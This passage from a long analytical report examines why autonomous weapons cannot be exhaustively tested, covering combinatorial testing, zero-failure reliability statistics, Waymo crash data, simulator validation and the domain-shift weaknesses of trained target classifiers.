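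The hardest omission to repair is a factor that nobody has listed. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the system's design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. Haug and colleagues class this as an "overlooked known", something obvious to any experienced driver that the designers failed to include. When designers discover such a factor and add it to the table, the total number of situations is multiplied again.

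Testing of the magnetic mines of 1972 had the same weakness, because nobody had thought to list solar activity as a factor. Adding it with three levels would only have tripled a presumably modest number of cases, and testers could have handled the extra ones.

### Grouping equivalent cases

Software engineers have long faced this rapid growth in combinations and do not usually try to test them all. They first sort inputs into equivalence classes, much as mine testers treat boots of equal weight as interchangeable. If the system handles one member of a class correctly, engineers assume it will handle the rest correctly too.

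Haug and colleagues already rely on this technique. A washing machine's scale can register thousands of different weights, but the model has only two weight levels because someone decided to treat all light loads as alike. After grouping each sensor's readings, testers can also group whole combinations of readings.

Suppose one of the drone's eight environmental factors is its position, which may be well inside its permitted area, near the edge or outside. Its software contains a written rule that blocks any attack outside the area, whatever the other readings. The correct response is then to hold fire in a third of the contingencies, about 2.3 billion. Engineers have to show that the rule overrides everything else and that the drone measures its position correctly, which may be difficult but does not take 2.3 billion tests.

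The grouping is reliable only if there is good reason to think the system treats the situations in each group alike. Haug and colleagues describe a neural network, a common kind of learned component, that was meant to recognise wolves but mistook a husky for one. All the wolves in its training pictures had stood in snow, as did the husky, and the network had learned to detect snow. Testers who sorted their pictures by animal would have put all the huskies in one class, although the network treated a husky on snow differently from a husky on grass.

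### How many factors does a failure need?

Testers can reduce the work further if failures depend on only a few factors at a time. Richard Kuhn and others at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have collected evidence on this since 1999. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a medical device that failed when its altitude adjustment was set to 0 metres and its flow volume to less than 2.2 litres a minute. Any test that included both conditions would have exposed the fault, regardless of any other settings.

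Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, brought together several collections of failures:

- In 109 recalls of medical devices, tests of every pair of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws. Only three needed more than two conditions, and the most complicated needed four.
- In bug reports for early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions were enough to trigger more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six.
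- The team also analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA system for scientific data. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, give the breakdown: a single value triggered 67% of the failures, combinations of at most two triggered 93%, and combinations of at most three triggered 98%.

The faults that survive into finished products are not necessarily more intricate than those found during development. In the 2004 data, failures in medical devices already on the market needed fewer conditions than failures in the NASA system, which was still in development. Some famous failures were simple as well. On the warship USS *Yorktown*, a zero in one database field led to a division by zero, which crashed the local network and disabled the ship.

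NIST now describes the pattern as a rule. In NIST's *Our Research Program*, Kuhn writes that all or nearly all software failures in thousands of reports involve no more than six interacting variables.

This evidence is limited. In the medical study, more than two-thirds of the 342 recall records lacked the detail needed to count the conditions. Failure reports also cover only faults that somebody noticed and diagnosed. A fault that needs eight conditions at once may go unnoticed for years, so the reports probably understate how common such faults are. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive" and notes that researchers in one of the studies had planted the errors themselves.

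The closest thing to an autonomous weapon in the 2004 review is the Remote Agent, an expert system that planned operations aboard NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human intervention. Tests of every pair of input values found over 80% of two kinds of flaw in its planning software, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. This result is much weaker than the one for medical devices, and the researchers did not establish how many conditions the remaining bugs required.

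### Covering arrays

If no failure takes more than t factors to trigger, testers only need to cover every combination of values for each set of t factors. This takes relatively few tests, because each test covers many combinations at once. A table of tests that includes every such combination at least once is called a covering array. When t is 2, the method is called pairwise testing.

If three factors might affect a drone's classifier and each has two levels, there are 2³ = 8 possible tests, but four are enough to cover every pair of levels from any two factors.

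| Test | Light | Weather | Netting on vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | No |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Yes |
| 3 | Night | Clear | Yes |
| 4 | Night | Rain | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their values. If the drone fails whenever it meets netting at night, it will fail test 3, but if it fails only when night, rain and netting occur together, it will pass all four tests.

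The saving is small with three factors but grows rapidly as factors are added. Ten two-level factors have 1,024 possible combinations, but 13 tests can cover every three-way combination. NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists the sizes of arrays that cover all four-way combinations of six-level factors. The array has 13,390 tests for 140 factors and 13,908 for 160. The twenty extra factors multiply the full number of combinations by more than 10¹⁵ but add less than 4% to the number of tests.

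The drone from the worked example has 6.9 billion contingencies. An array that covers all six-way combinations needs at least 4⁶ = 4,096 tests, because any six of the drone's four-level features can be combined in that many ways. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo estimated that practical arrays may be two or three times the minimum, so the drone would need up to about 12,000 tests. At one test a second, these would take less than three and a half hours, compared with 218 years for all 6.9 billion contingencies.

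However, each row needs a known correct answer, and any doubts about the classes or the failure data also apply to the method. Kuhn and his co-authors considered such testing equivalent to exhaustive testing only if behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events and each variable has a small set of discrete values. They warned that it might work less well for real-time software, although it might still suit some subsystems. An autonomous weapon responds in real time to readings that vary continuously. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls the approach "effectively exhaustive" but adds that it is not guaranteed to find every defect.

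### Do the savings carry over to learned components?

Most of this evidence comes from programs whose rules people wrote. Many faults in such programs are deterministic, so testers need to try a failing combination only once to discover it. By contrast, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), a team from Virginia Tech and NIST, point out that a learned model's behavior depends on how often each combination occurred in its training data, and a single occurrence may have no effect. Recording only whether a combination is present is therefore not enough. In the team's pilot experiments, uneven coverage of combinations sometimes lowered and sometimes raised a model's performance, and more data did not always correct the effect.

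*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reviews several ways researchers have adapted the method. One of these, LV-CIT, builds composite pictures so that every combination of a few kinds of object appears in at least one picture. For a weapon, such a test might show whether a classifier still recognises a bus when a tank is beside it.

Tests that vary a few factors at a time can predict a learned model's *average* performance when more of them vary together. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva, Hartung and a fourth co-author, 2026) examined five models, including one that detects objects in driving scenes and one that reads traffic signs. The team altered the inputs in up to four ways at once, for example by changing a picture's scale, contrast and brightness. Three kinds of alteration at six levels each, including no alteration, give 216 combinations. The team tested the 91 that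 involve at most two alterations and trained a second model on the results to predict the other 125. The aggregate error over three- and four-way combinations was below 7%, but where all three alterations were strong, the error reached up to about 11 percentage points.

But averages can hide many individual failures. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) studied four fairly small models that answer questions about pictures. They degraded the picture in 20 ways, the wording of the question in 20 ways, and both together in all 400 combinations. In one case, a model correctly answered "black" when either the picture was slightly blurred or the question contained misread characters, but answered "brown" with both changes.

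For the two strongest models, both from the Qwen family, Wan and Wang looked at the questions that a model had answered correctly after each change alone. When changes were combined, fewer than 0.6% of the answers to these questions were wrong. But the errors were spread over many questions, and the models answered 26–29% of the questions incorrectly under at least one combination.

Across the four models, pairwise arrays of 25 tests found on average only 51% to 57% of these vulnerable questions. Trying the strongest changes first found more, and for the Qwen models, an order based on other models' past failures found more still, about 80%. The comparison somewhat disadvantages covering arrays. Wan and Wang defined four factors, the kind and strength of the change to the picture and the kind and strength of the change to the question, and many failures required a particular setting of all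 four. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei had already warned that pairwise tests may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more. But with only four factors, an array that covers all four-way combinations is the full set of 400 tests, so it saves nothing.

Testers also could not rely on the worst conditions to stand in for milder ones. Of the questions that the Qwen models answered correctly under all 25 of the strongest combinations, they got 11–14% wrong under some weaker combination. Testers can infer a mine's response to heavier loads from its response to a lighter one, but they could not make similar inferences about the models that Wan and Wang tested. This was partly due to the test design, because a stronger change to a question could put the spelling mistakes in different places. In the real world, too, worse weather or heavier camouflage does not simply add to the milder conditions.

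Covering arrays are also poorly suited to estimating how often a learned component will be right, because they deliberately give rare combinations as much weight as common ones. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows the effect with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Testing it on 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs gives an accuracy of 94%, and reversing the numbers gives 86%. For use in Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, the right figure is 90.7%.

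*Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) supports this with an experiment on a learned object detector. Test sets chosen to cover all two-, three- or four-way combinations did not reproduce the quality figures given by the detector's developer, and the paper concludes that such test sets never will. Wiesbrock's example suggests a partial remedy, because either tester could have reached 90.7% by weighting the results for cats and dogs according to their actual numbers. That requires enough tests of each kind and a reliable operational profile, and an enemy can change a weapon's profile.

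Testers can usefully check for both coverage and representativeness. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) proposes an order for these checks on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, based on the objectives of the European Union's aviation safety agency. Engineers first check whether their data reflects the conditions in which the system will operate, and add data where it doesn't. They look for missing combinations only after that, because any data they added later would change the mix and invalidate the check.

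### What follows from 6.9 billion

Haug, Marks and Dembski show with their model that nobody can list and test every contingency of a weapon that combines many readings in many kinds of surroundings. Faster computers only postpone the problem, because a few more factors cancel out any gain in speed. Engineers can test such a weapon exhaustively only if they can justify grouping its contingencies into a manageable number of classes, and they often cannot when the weapon has a learned component.

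A large number of contingencies does not by itself rule out useful assurance. The zero-failure formula used for the mine does not depend on that number. Showing 99% reliability at 95% confidence takes 299 successes in a row whether there are 162 contingencies or 6.9 billion, provided that testers draw the situations at random according to the operational profile. But when there are more contingencies, a weapon can pass the same test and still fail in more of them. If all the drone's contingencies were equally common, it could be 99% reliable and fail in 69 million of them, and an enemy would need to find only one that was easy to reproduce.

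## What can trials and simulation prove about a complex weapon?

Testers who cannot try every contingency have to take a sample, which can only put an upper limit on how often a weapon goes wrong. Suppose a government wants 95% confidence that a drone will engage wrongfully in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters. Testers would need 29,956 trials without an error, by the zero-failure formula used for the mine.

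A trial helps to measure how often a drone makes a particular mistake only if the drone could have made that mistake during the trial. Thirty thousand flights over an empty range, or attacks on a thousand obvious tanks, show almost nothing about what the drone will do when it encounters a bus. The trials have to include buses, ambulances, farmers and surrendering soldiers, in roughly the proportions the drone would encounter in use.

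A limit of 1 in 10,000 is also less strict than it sounds. A drone that assesses 50 people and vehicles per sortie would have 50,000 encounters in 1,000 sorties, so at the limit it would commit about five wrongful engagements.

Testers can allow for a few errors, but each one makes the trials much longer.

| Errors allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
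| 0 | 29,956 |
| 1 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | about 63,000 |
| 5 | about 105,000 |

Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they extend the trials after every mistake until the numbers look acceptable, their real confidence is below 95%. As with mines, a good design can still fail the test. For example, a drone with a true error rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 26% chance of making at least one error in 29,956 trials.

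These figures assume that the trials are independent, but encounters on the same sortie are not, because they share the same light, weather and terrain. Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of encounters in a group and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. With 50 encounters per sortie and a modest ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 5.9. The testers would need roughly 177,000 encounters on more than 3,500 sorties, compared with 600 sorties if all encounters were independent.

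### Lessons from aircraft software

Engineers who build flight controls met this problem decades ago, with much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, more than a million years, before its first failure on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and the builders of such expensive systems can rarely afford to test more than ten.

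Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, explained that statistics can be applied to software because its surroundings supply inputs in an unpredictable order. The software itself does not wear out, and it either handles a given input correctly or doesn't. They treated it as a black box and assumed a constant chance of failure per input. If that chance varied over time, they noted, even more testing would be necessary.

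They also examined whether engineers could save time by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after engineers removed one bug to less than 0.1% after they removed six. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

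The exception Butler and Finelli found was a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the one-in-a-billion standard takes about 16 months. This is relevant to weapons because a drone processes many camera images a second but may make only a few decisions to strike on each sortie, and a simulator could run through those decisions quickly. Butler and Finelli cautioned, however, that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that testers must also check whether every answer was right.

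Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record should lead someone to expect. If a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer had no prior opinion of its reliability, then

P(no failure during a further time t) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. The same reasoning applies approximately to a count of encounters. After 30,000 error-free trials, a drone has a 91% chance of completing the next 3,000 encounters without an error, but only a 50% chance of completing the next 30,000 without one. An army that expects to use the drone much more in war than in testing should therefore expect errors that testing did not reveal.

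Good reasons to trust the design can justify a more optimistic forecast. But Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, and can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing begins. A developer's past successes also provide limited reassurance. By their formula, a method known only to have succeeded n times out of n has a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding again, which is only 86% after five successes.

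Testing a weapon may still be worthwhile despite these results. Thirty thousand trials is a large programme, but it would take far less than a million years, and Littlewood and Strigini observed that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), by Rob Ashmore of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that engineers can put a figure on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini later objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate. They said the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

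### Self-driving cars after 271 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure formula to cars. At the time, there were about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet's death rate was no higher, its developers would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

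More ambitious claims need more miles.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate (no failures seen) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The estimate is within 20% of the true rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| The rate is 20% better than the human rate | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. Kalra and Paddock called their figures optimistic because they treated the human rate as known and fixed, although people underreport injuries and the death rate had fallen considerably since 1994. They concluded that developers could not show that their cars were safe by test-driving alone before selling them.

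No fleet of the time was close to these distances. Google's 55 cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. The project later became Waymo, a driverless taxi company, whose cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026. Waymo's *Safety Impact* reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95%, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

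These are the company's own figures, and they depend on choices it made. For example, it raised the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another criticism, that comparing new robotaxis with the average human-driven car, which may be old, mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. An insurance comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles partly addresses this. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern assistance systems, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

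The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made a separate comparison. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less than people* (2026) counted 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4% higher. The Austin result is very weak evidence because it covers only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the study's average human rate, drivers would have about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would change the result greatly. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and now reports 84% fewer injury crashes there.

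Large differences also take less testing to detect than small ones. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 161 million miles was for detecting a 20% reduction in injuries. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison in which Kusano and colleagues found an 80% reduction in injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles. Testers would likewise need fewer trials to show that a weapon makes far fewer mistakes than the alternative, provided that someone had measured how often the alternative makes them.

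Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough for a useful comparison of their death rate with that of human drivers. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles, which is too few, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) notes that Waymo cannot yet isolate fatal crashes in its statistics. The fleet has nearly reached 275 million miles, but that figure assumed a record without any deaths. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car struck and killed the rider, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*.

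Kalra and Paddock were therefore right about what developers could prove before release. Waymo's evidence on injuries comes largely from a service that already carries passengers. An armed force could learn about a weapon the same way, by using it in war and counting its mistakes, but some of those mistakes would kill civilians. The count would also be much less reliable. American regulators require Waymo to report every crash, but a drone's operator may never learn who was in the vehicle it destroyed.

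### Why a war is harder to sample than a road

Test results describe a weapon in a particular mix of situations. Suppose that a drone commits a wrongful engagement in 1 of 100,000 encounters in open country, but in 1 of 500 in towns. If towns account for 1% of encounters, its overall error rate is

0.99 × 1/100,000 + 0.01 × 1/500 ≈ 1/33,000

which is well within the limit of 1 in 10,000. If the fighting then moves and half of the encounters take place in towns, the rate rises to about 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit, although nothing about the drone has changed.

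Testers would get little warning of this from the trials. Towns make up 1% of the mix, so only about 300 of the 29,956 trials take place in one. Even if all 300 are free of errors, the error rate in towns could still be nearly 1%. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers could not test a program in one environment and then calculate its reliability in another. They knew of no adequate way to measure how much "stress" an environment places on software.

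Waymo has partly avoided this difficulty by choosing where it drives. Its comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas and excludes freeways. In May 2026, according to *Data*, it paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites. An army can also restrict where its drones operate, but it may have to give up a military advantage, and the enemy may fight exactly where the drones are not allowed.

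#### The enemy chooses the worst case

An enemy can change the operational profile on purpose, so a weapon's worst error rate matters more than its average. Testers could therefore require the drone to meet the limit separately in every kind of surroundings. The drone in the earlier worked example had 6,561 combinations of surroundings, so this would take about 197 million error-free trials, unless testers could justify grouping some combinations.

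Before a war, planners may not know where they will fight, what vehicles the enemy will use or how many civilians will stay behind. War games help because a team playing the enemy can deliberately look for weaknesses in the weapon. A team that finds one has proved that it exists. Finding none is encouraging, but testers can't calculate an error rate from that result, because the team did not choose its attacks at random and the real enemy will have more time and a stronger motive.

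#### A new version needs new evidence

Marks, in Mind Matters, described a contest in which the enemy finds a way to disrupt the weapon, its developers build a countermeasure, and the enemy looks for a way around it. Each countermeasure is likely to change the software, so 30,000 trials of the old version without a failure would not test the new one.

How much of the earlier test evidence still applies after a change to the weapon depends on what was changed. If engineers can show that an update affects only the radio, they have little reason to repeat every trial of target recognition. But an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini called the possible loss of reliability "unbounded". They thought testing could restore confidence only if the new version ran for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

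Repairs also bring diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini reported that the total testing time for a command-and-control system grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find a fault sooner if it causes frequent failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

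Driverless cars receive updates too, so Waymo's 271 million miles were driven by a succession of different versions. Pooling the miles is reasonable if each version is at least as safe as the last. Waymo added 50 million miles in three months, which is fast enough to detect a large rise in the rate of minor injuries. No peacetime weapons programme produces relevant encounters nearly that quickly.

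### What simulation adds

A simulator can run a million encounters overnight, far more than live trials can. It can also include situations too dangerous to stage, and repeat an encounter with only the light or the angle changed. When a simulated drone attacks a bus, engineers can replay the event and look for the cause. If they can then reproduce the mistake with a real drone and a dummy bus, they have found a real fault, even if the simulator was crude.

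A clean record in simulation is weaker evidence than a failure. Let p be the drone's error rate in encounters that the simulator represents faithfully, and let u be the share of real encounters that it does not represent faithfully. In the worst case, the drone gets all of those wrong, so

real error rate ≤ p + u

A million error-free simulator runs put p, the drone's error rate in simulation, below about 3 in a million. But if the simulator misrepresents 1% of real encounters, perhaps because it has no burning buildings or no pickup trucks carrying families, the upper bound on the real error rate is still about 1%. The actual rate may be much lower. If the drone makes the wrong choice in 5% of those encounters, its real error rate is about 1 in 2,000. More runs of the same simulator would lower the bound on p without reducing u, the share of real encounters it misrepresents.

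The simulator would have to be faithful for more than 99.99% of encounters to support a claim of 1 in 10,000 by this reasoning alone. Engineers can collect some of the evidence without firing anything, for example by flying the drone's sensors over real towns and roads and comparing the recordings with simulated ones. In peacetime, however, they will usually have to record in their own country, which may differ from the places where the drone would be used.

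#### Checking the simulator

Engineers first verify that the simulator's code does what its designers intended. They then validate the simulator by comparing its output with measurements, first for parts such as the camera, the aerodynamics and the radio link, then for whole engagements. The most convincing test is to record the simulator's prediction before a live trial and compare it with the result. Finally, someone must decide whether the simulator is good enough for a stated purpose, because a model that accurately predicts a drone's flight path may still be useless for predicting how its classifier will label a muddy ambulance.

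A few live trials are a weak check on a simulator. Suppose the simulator predicts the drone will recognise a target 95% of the time, but the true figure is 85%. The testers run 20 live trials and will reject the simulator if the drone misses at least four times, which would happen less than 2% of the time if the prediction were right. They will catch the error only about 35% of the time. Twenty trials will hardly ever reveal an error in the simulated rate of rare events, which the simulator was built to estimate.

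Someone or something also has to judge each simulated strike. Software testers call this judge an oracle. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on their earlier work and observed that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. Other doubts now limited what testing could show, such as whether the test equipment and the oracle were completely trustworthy. If an oracle overlooks half of the wrongful engagements, testers need twice as many clean runs to support the same claim. If the people who wrote the oracle and the people who built the drone both wrongly assumed, for example, that anyone carrying a long object is armed, no number of runs will expose the mistake.

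In the Geneva negotiations, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, has argued in *Box IV* (2026) that realistic simulations can only indicate how "simpler, deterministic" weapons will behave. Determinism seems to be the wrong dividing line, because a trained classifier can give the same answer to the same image every time and still respond to details that no simulator reproduces. The coalition's point about complexity is stronger, since a simulator has more chances to be wrong when a weapon responds to more features of its surroundings. Even so, simulation can reveal faults in complex weapons, and a ban on relying on it would leave those faults to be discovered in battle.

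### What military trials have found

The American research agency DARPA tested software that flies a fighter aircraft, first in simulation and then in flight. In its AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, a program by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated combat. The program had perfect information about its opponent's position, which no real sensor provides, and it favoured head-on gun attacks that Air Force training rules forbid. The score, though good evidence about the simulated contest, was therefore much weaker evidence of how the program would perform in real combat.

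Between December 2022 and September 2023, DARPA and the Air Force flew related software on the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots aboard. According to DARPA, the teams made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that period. Because the software kept changing, the flights don't count as 21 trials of one system. Even 21 flawless flights of an unchanged system would only have put its failure rate below about 13% per flight, by the zero-failure formula.

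Building a trustworthy simulator can take longer than the live trials. The F-35, a crewed fighter, began its formal operational tests in December 2018. Some of the threats it was designed to face were too numerous or too advanced to recreate on a range, so the Pentagon also required 64 missions in a simulator, the Joint Simulation Environment. Pilots did not finish them until September 2023, largely because the simulator had taken years longer than planned to build and validate.

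The US Navy's trials of uncrewed boats in 2025 exposed more basic problems. Reuters reported in August that one boat had stalled during a test off California in July. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat, from a different manufacturer, ran into its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. In a separate test some weeks earlier, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water, where he was rescued. Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other suppliers.

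Neither accident involved a choice of target, but both arose from faults between systems, which a trial of one boat by itself would probably have missed. They also show why live trials are worth their cost, since a simulator includes a broken link between two companies' software only if somebody thought to model it. But nobody can calculate a failure rate from the two accidents without knowing how many runs the Navy made.

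A US National Academies committee reported in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force* (2023) that the Air Force was at an early stage in testing AI-enabled systems and had no standard, repeatable process for it. The committee favoured testing throughout a system's life, including after delivery, which makes sense if both the software and the operational profile keep changing.

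### Soldiers are not exhaustively tested either

Armies do not test recruits in every situation before issuing them rifles, and soldiers sometimes kill the wrong people through fear, fatigue or malice. Gunners fire shells without proof that every one will land where it should. If exhaustive testing were the standard, armed forces could use neither soldiers nor artillery. On this view, an autonomous weapon should be judged by whether it makes fewer mistakes than the people and weapons it would replace.

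Exhaustive testing does not appear necessary for a machine to be safer than a human. Waymo has not tested every contingency, yet its cars appear to injure fewer people than human drivers do. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued that even a moderately dependable surgical robot might reduce risk, because human surgeons make many mistakes.

The comparison with shells is weaker. A shell's flight varies smoothly with the charge, the angle and the wind, so gunners can test at several ranges and interpolate between them. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that software lacks this continuity, because a small change in its input can produce a completely different output. Trials of a drone that chooses its own target also have to test that choice, which a person makes when firing a shell.

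Nobody can list everything that influences soldiers' choices, but their mistakes are at least partly independent of one another. If each of 1,000 soldiers independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrongful shooting on a given day, the army can expect an average of one a day, and a day with six or more would be very rare. Drones that run the same software can fail together, as the sea mines did in the solar storm of 1972. If 1,000 drones all fail on one day in 1,000, the average is the same, but all 1,000 wrongful engagements happen on a single day, probably before anyone can work out what is happening.

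A fair comparison also needs a human error rate. IIHS could compare Waymo with human drivers because it had records of about 900,000 police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles. Armies keep no comparable count of how often soldiers hold their fire when they meet someone they should not shoot, so even if a drone made no errors in 30,000 trials, there would be no measured human rate to compare it with.

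## What changes when a weapon learns from data or acts in a group?

Harpy's engineers wrote a rule for which radar signals the munition should attack, so a tester can check its response to any signal against that rule. A drone that recognises tanks with a trained image classifier has no such rule. Its developers wrote the training program and chose the pictures, and training produced the part of the software that distinguishes a tank from a bus.

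### From picture to strike

The drone's camera turns the scene into a grid of numbers. The classifier multiplies and adds these numbers in many successive layers, using millions of internal values called weights, and ends with one raw score z for each class it knows. A formula called softmax then turns the raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

score for class k = e^(z_k) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j)

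Suppose the raw scores are 4 for a tank, 1 for a lorry and 0.5 for a bus. Softmax gives the tank a score of 0.93, so a drone with a threshold of 0.9 strikes. In a slightly different picture, the raw score for a bus might be 2, which lowers the tank's score to 0.84, so the drone does not strike.

The final step, "strike if the tank score is at least 0.9", is a written rule as simple as the mine's, and testers can check it in minutes. But no document specifies which pictures should score at least 0.9. People recognise tanks easily but can't express how they do it as a rule about pixels, so developers supply labelled examples, and training adjusts the weights until the scores agree with most of the labels. A picture without a label has no stated right answer until someone looks at it and decides.

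Softmax also divides a fixed total score among the classifier's classes. If the only classes are tanks, lorries and buses, a tractor's score is still divided among those three, and "tank" may get most of it. Developers can add a "none of these" class, but they have to train the classifier on examples of that too.

The examples themselves may be wrong. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) revised a public collection of pictures of surface landmines, which researchers use to develop detectors for clearance teams. In one part of the original collection, the labels for the two mine types were swapped. On that part, five detectors trained on the original labels had a mean score of 10.1 for average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds more targets and raises fewer false alarms. After the team corrected the swap, the same answers had a mean score of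 35.0.

### New places and new angles

Even with correct labels, the detectors did much worse in a new location. Lekhak and colleagues trained 35 detectors on pictures from Italy, then tested them on other Italian pictures and on pictures from the United States, where the slopes, viewpoints and surroundings were different. All 35 were less accurate on the American pictures. The average score for the five versions of YOLOv8, a popular detector, fell from 87.5 to 42.9.

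The size of the loss was hard to predict from the Italian results. The best detector there, with a score of 90.8, was a YOLO model, and most of the YOLO models scored below about 53 on the American pictures. RF-DETR-Large, a detector of another type, fell only from 88.0 to 79.9. An army that tested both types at home and bought the higher scorer could easily have chosen the one that would do worse abroad.

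Military pictures present a similar difficulty. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a collection of public pictures of military vehicles, most of them high-quality with the vehicle in the centre. It supplements the collection with frames from videos filmed in Ukraine and pictures from trials that included bad weather, camouflage and small, distant objects. According to *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), recognising military vehicles "remains a considerable challenge" because most developers rely on public pictures.

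A change of viewing angle alone can make a trained network much less accurate. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks to identify 40 types of civilian vehicle in images from synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud. At the angles used in training, they were usually right more than 70% of the time, and over 80% with a single training angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the radar looked down at an angle 15 degrees away from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees away and 26% at 45 degrees away. A drone that dives on its target may pass through a similar range of angles within seconds.

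Adding training images of some objects from a new angle can make a network worse at recognising the objects left out. When Shaya added images at the new angle for most vehicle types but not for a few, the network recognised the missing types only 9.0% of the time at a 45-degree gap, compared with 22.4% when no type had images at that angle. In most of the errors, the network labelled a missing type as one it had been trained on at that angle. If the effect carries over to weapons, an army that collects many new pictures of enemy tanks and none of local buses might make its drone more likely to mistake a bus for a tank.

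Training on images from the new place can reduce the loss of accuracy, and so can training on synthetic ones. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025), Fang, Jeon and colleagues, including US Army researchers, used synthetic aerial images to improve the average precision of vehicle detectors by 4–23% compared with training only on the original location. This helps if developers know which new place to prepare for.

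### Right answers for the wrong reasons

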